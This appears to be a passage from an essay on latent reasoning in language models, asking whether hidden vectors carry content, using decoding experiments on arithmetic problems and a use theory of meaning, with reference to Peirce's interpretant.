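Removing a hidden state can change a model's performance even when swapping it for one from another problem does not. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) proposes swapping vectors between problems because this should change the answers if the vectors encode reasoning steps. In a visual system that *CALR* (2026) tested, removing the hidden interface lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points, but vectors from different problems were interchangeable. The paper calls these vectors control signals.

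*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that whether a model needs hidden steps depends on the task. Where the steps had a large influence, they could lead a model to the right answer even after researchers had corrupted parts of the prompt.

### Steps that researchers can decode

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable content only in the arithmetic problems, where models trained to answer through vectors needed some of those vectors. They applied the output step to each vector and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, the task is to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the model's hidden steps, the top token was "30" at one point, "40" at a later one and "70" at the end. The factors 3 and 10 appeared among the candidates before "30",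 and 5 and 8 before "40".

A program searched for complete solutions of this kind, with each number appearing before any result that depended on it. It found one for 65 to 93 per cent of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for a smaller share of the rest. With ten candidates from every vector, some small numbers are bound to appear by chance, so the researchers tried a stricter method that didn't start from a known solution. They generated possible steps, changed the numbers in the question, and checked whether the decoded tokens changed as those steps implied. This confirmed a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

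Changing the question is a weaker test than changing the vector. In the Dallas experiment, researchers replaced Texas with another place inside the model, and the model answered with that place's capital. The corresponding test here would be to replace "30" with "50" in the hidden step and see whether the model answers 90.

### One content, several or none

The vector (A + B + C)/√3 has a fairly definite content on a theory of use. The next step extends each part separately, so removing C would remove E from the next vector and leave D. Adding F by mistake would make the vector wrong about F but not about B or C. We can count its content as one set of points or as three contents, just as we can count a shopping list as one message or several, and the choice makes no difference to how the machine works.

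How the parts combine matters more. The vector could mean that B and C are both within reach, which is false if C is not. Or it could mean that the right path probably goes through B but may go through C, which can be true even if B leads to a dead end. The proof's construction fits the first reading, since later steps follow every branch. Hao and colleagues favour something like the second, because they treat the probabilities as estimates of how promising each branch is. In the problem about Alex, all four categories were one step away, so a vector that listed them would be correct, while one that rated "lempus" the most promising would be a poor estimate.

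Researchers could tell these readings apart by gradually reducing one part of a vector. If the parts are a list of branches, the later steps should keep following the branch that part represents until the part is nearly gone. If the parts are estimates, the model should become steadily less likely to end up on that branch as the part shrinks.

According to a use theory of content, the interchangeable vectors in *CALR* have no content about the particular problem, because the rest of the system responds to all of them in the same way. At most they mean that it is time to answer. Some may still carry information about the problem, which a defender of the latent-information account would count as content.

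### Whether the output step is an interpreter

The word a model produces is a poor guide to what its hidden state meant, even though the output step seems a natural place for meaning to enter, since it turns numbers into words. With h = (2, 1), the model chooses "habit" about one time in four, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the state had meant "habit". Zhu and colleagues compare the choice of a token to the collapse of a quantum state into one outcome. The comparison is imperfect because choosing a word leaves h unchanged, so running the output step again can produce "rabbit".

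The repeated-layer model raises another difficulty for the view that the coda gives states their content. With 16 repeats, the coda reads the sixteenth state, but with 32, the same state comes halfway through and the coda doesn't read it. Whether the sixteenth state had content would then depend on what happened after it.

Peirce distinguished the interpreter of a sign from the interpretant the sign produces. The chosen word could count as an interpretant, but so could the next hidden state, so the distinction doesn't single out the output step. The output step matters mainly because, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) explains, training scores only the visible words and never the hidden vectors directly. If the vectors have functions, they got them by helping to produce those words.

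After training, the hidden steps don't need the output step. Hao and colleagues leave the model's word probabilities undefined during the hidden steps because the vectors there are not meant to become words. When researchers decode "30" from one of these vectors, they use the model's table of word vectors to do something the model doesn't do at that point. The reading is still less arbitrary than most, because GPT-2 uses the same table to convert input words into vectors. A high score for "30" therefore means that the hidden vector points in roughly the same direction as the one the model receives as input for "30".

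Suppose an engineer gives the output step its own copy of the table and swaps the rows for "30" and "40". A model that writes its reasoning would write "40" for Carmen's crosswords, take that as input and probably give a wrong answer. In a Coconut model, the swap would change what researchers decode from the hidden steps but not the vectors themselves, and the model would still answer 70.
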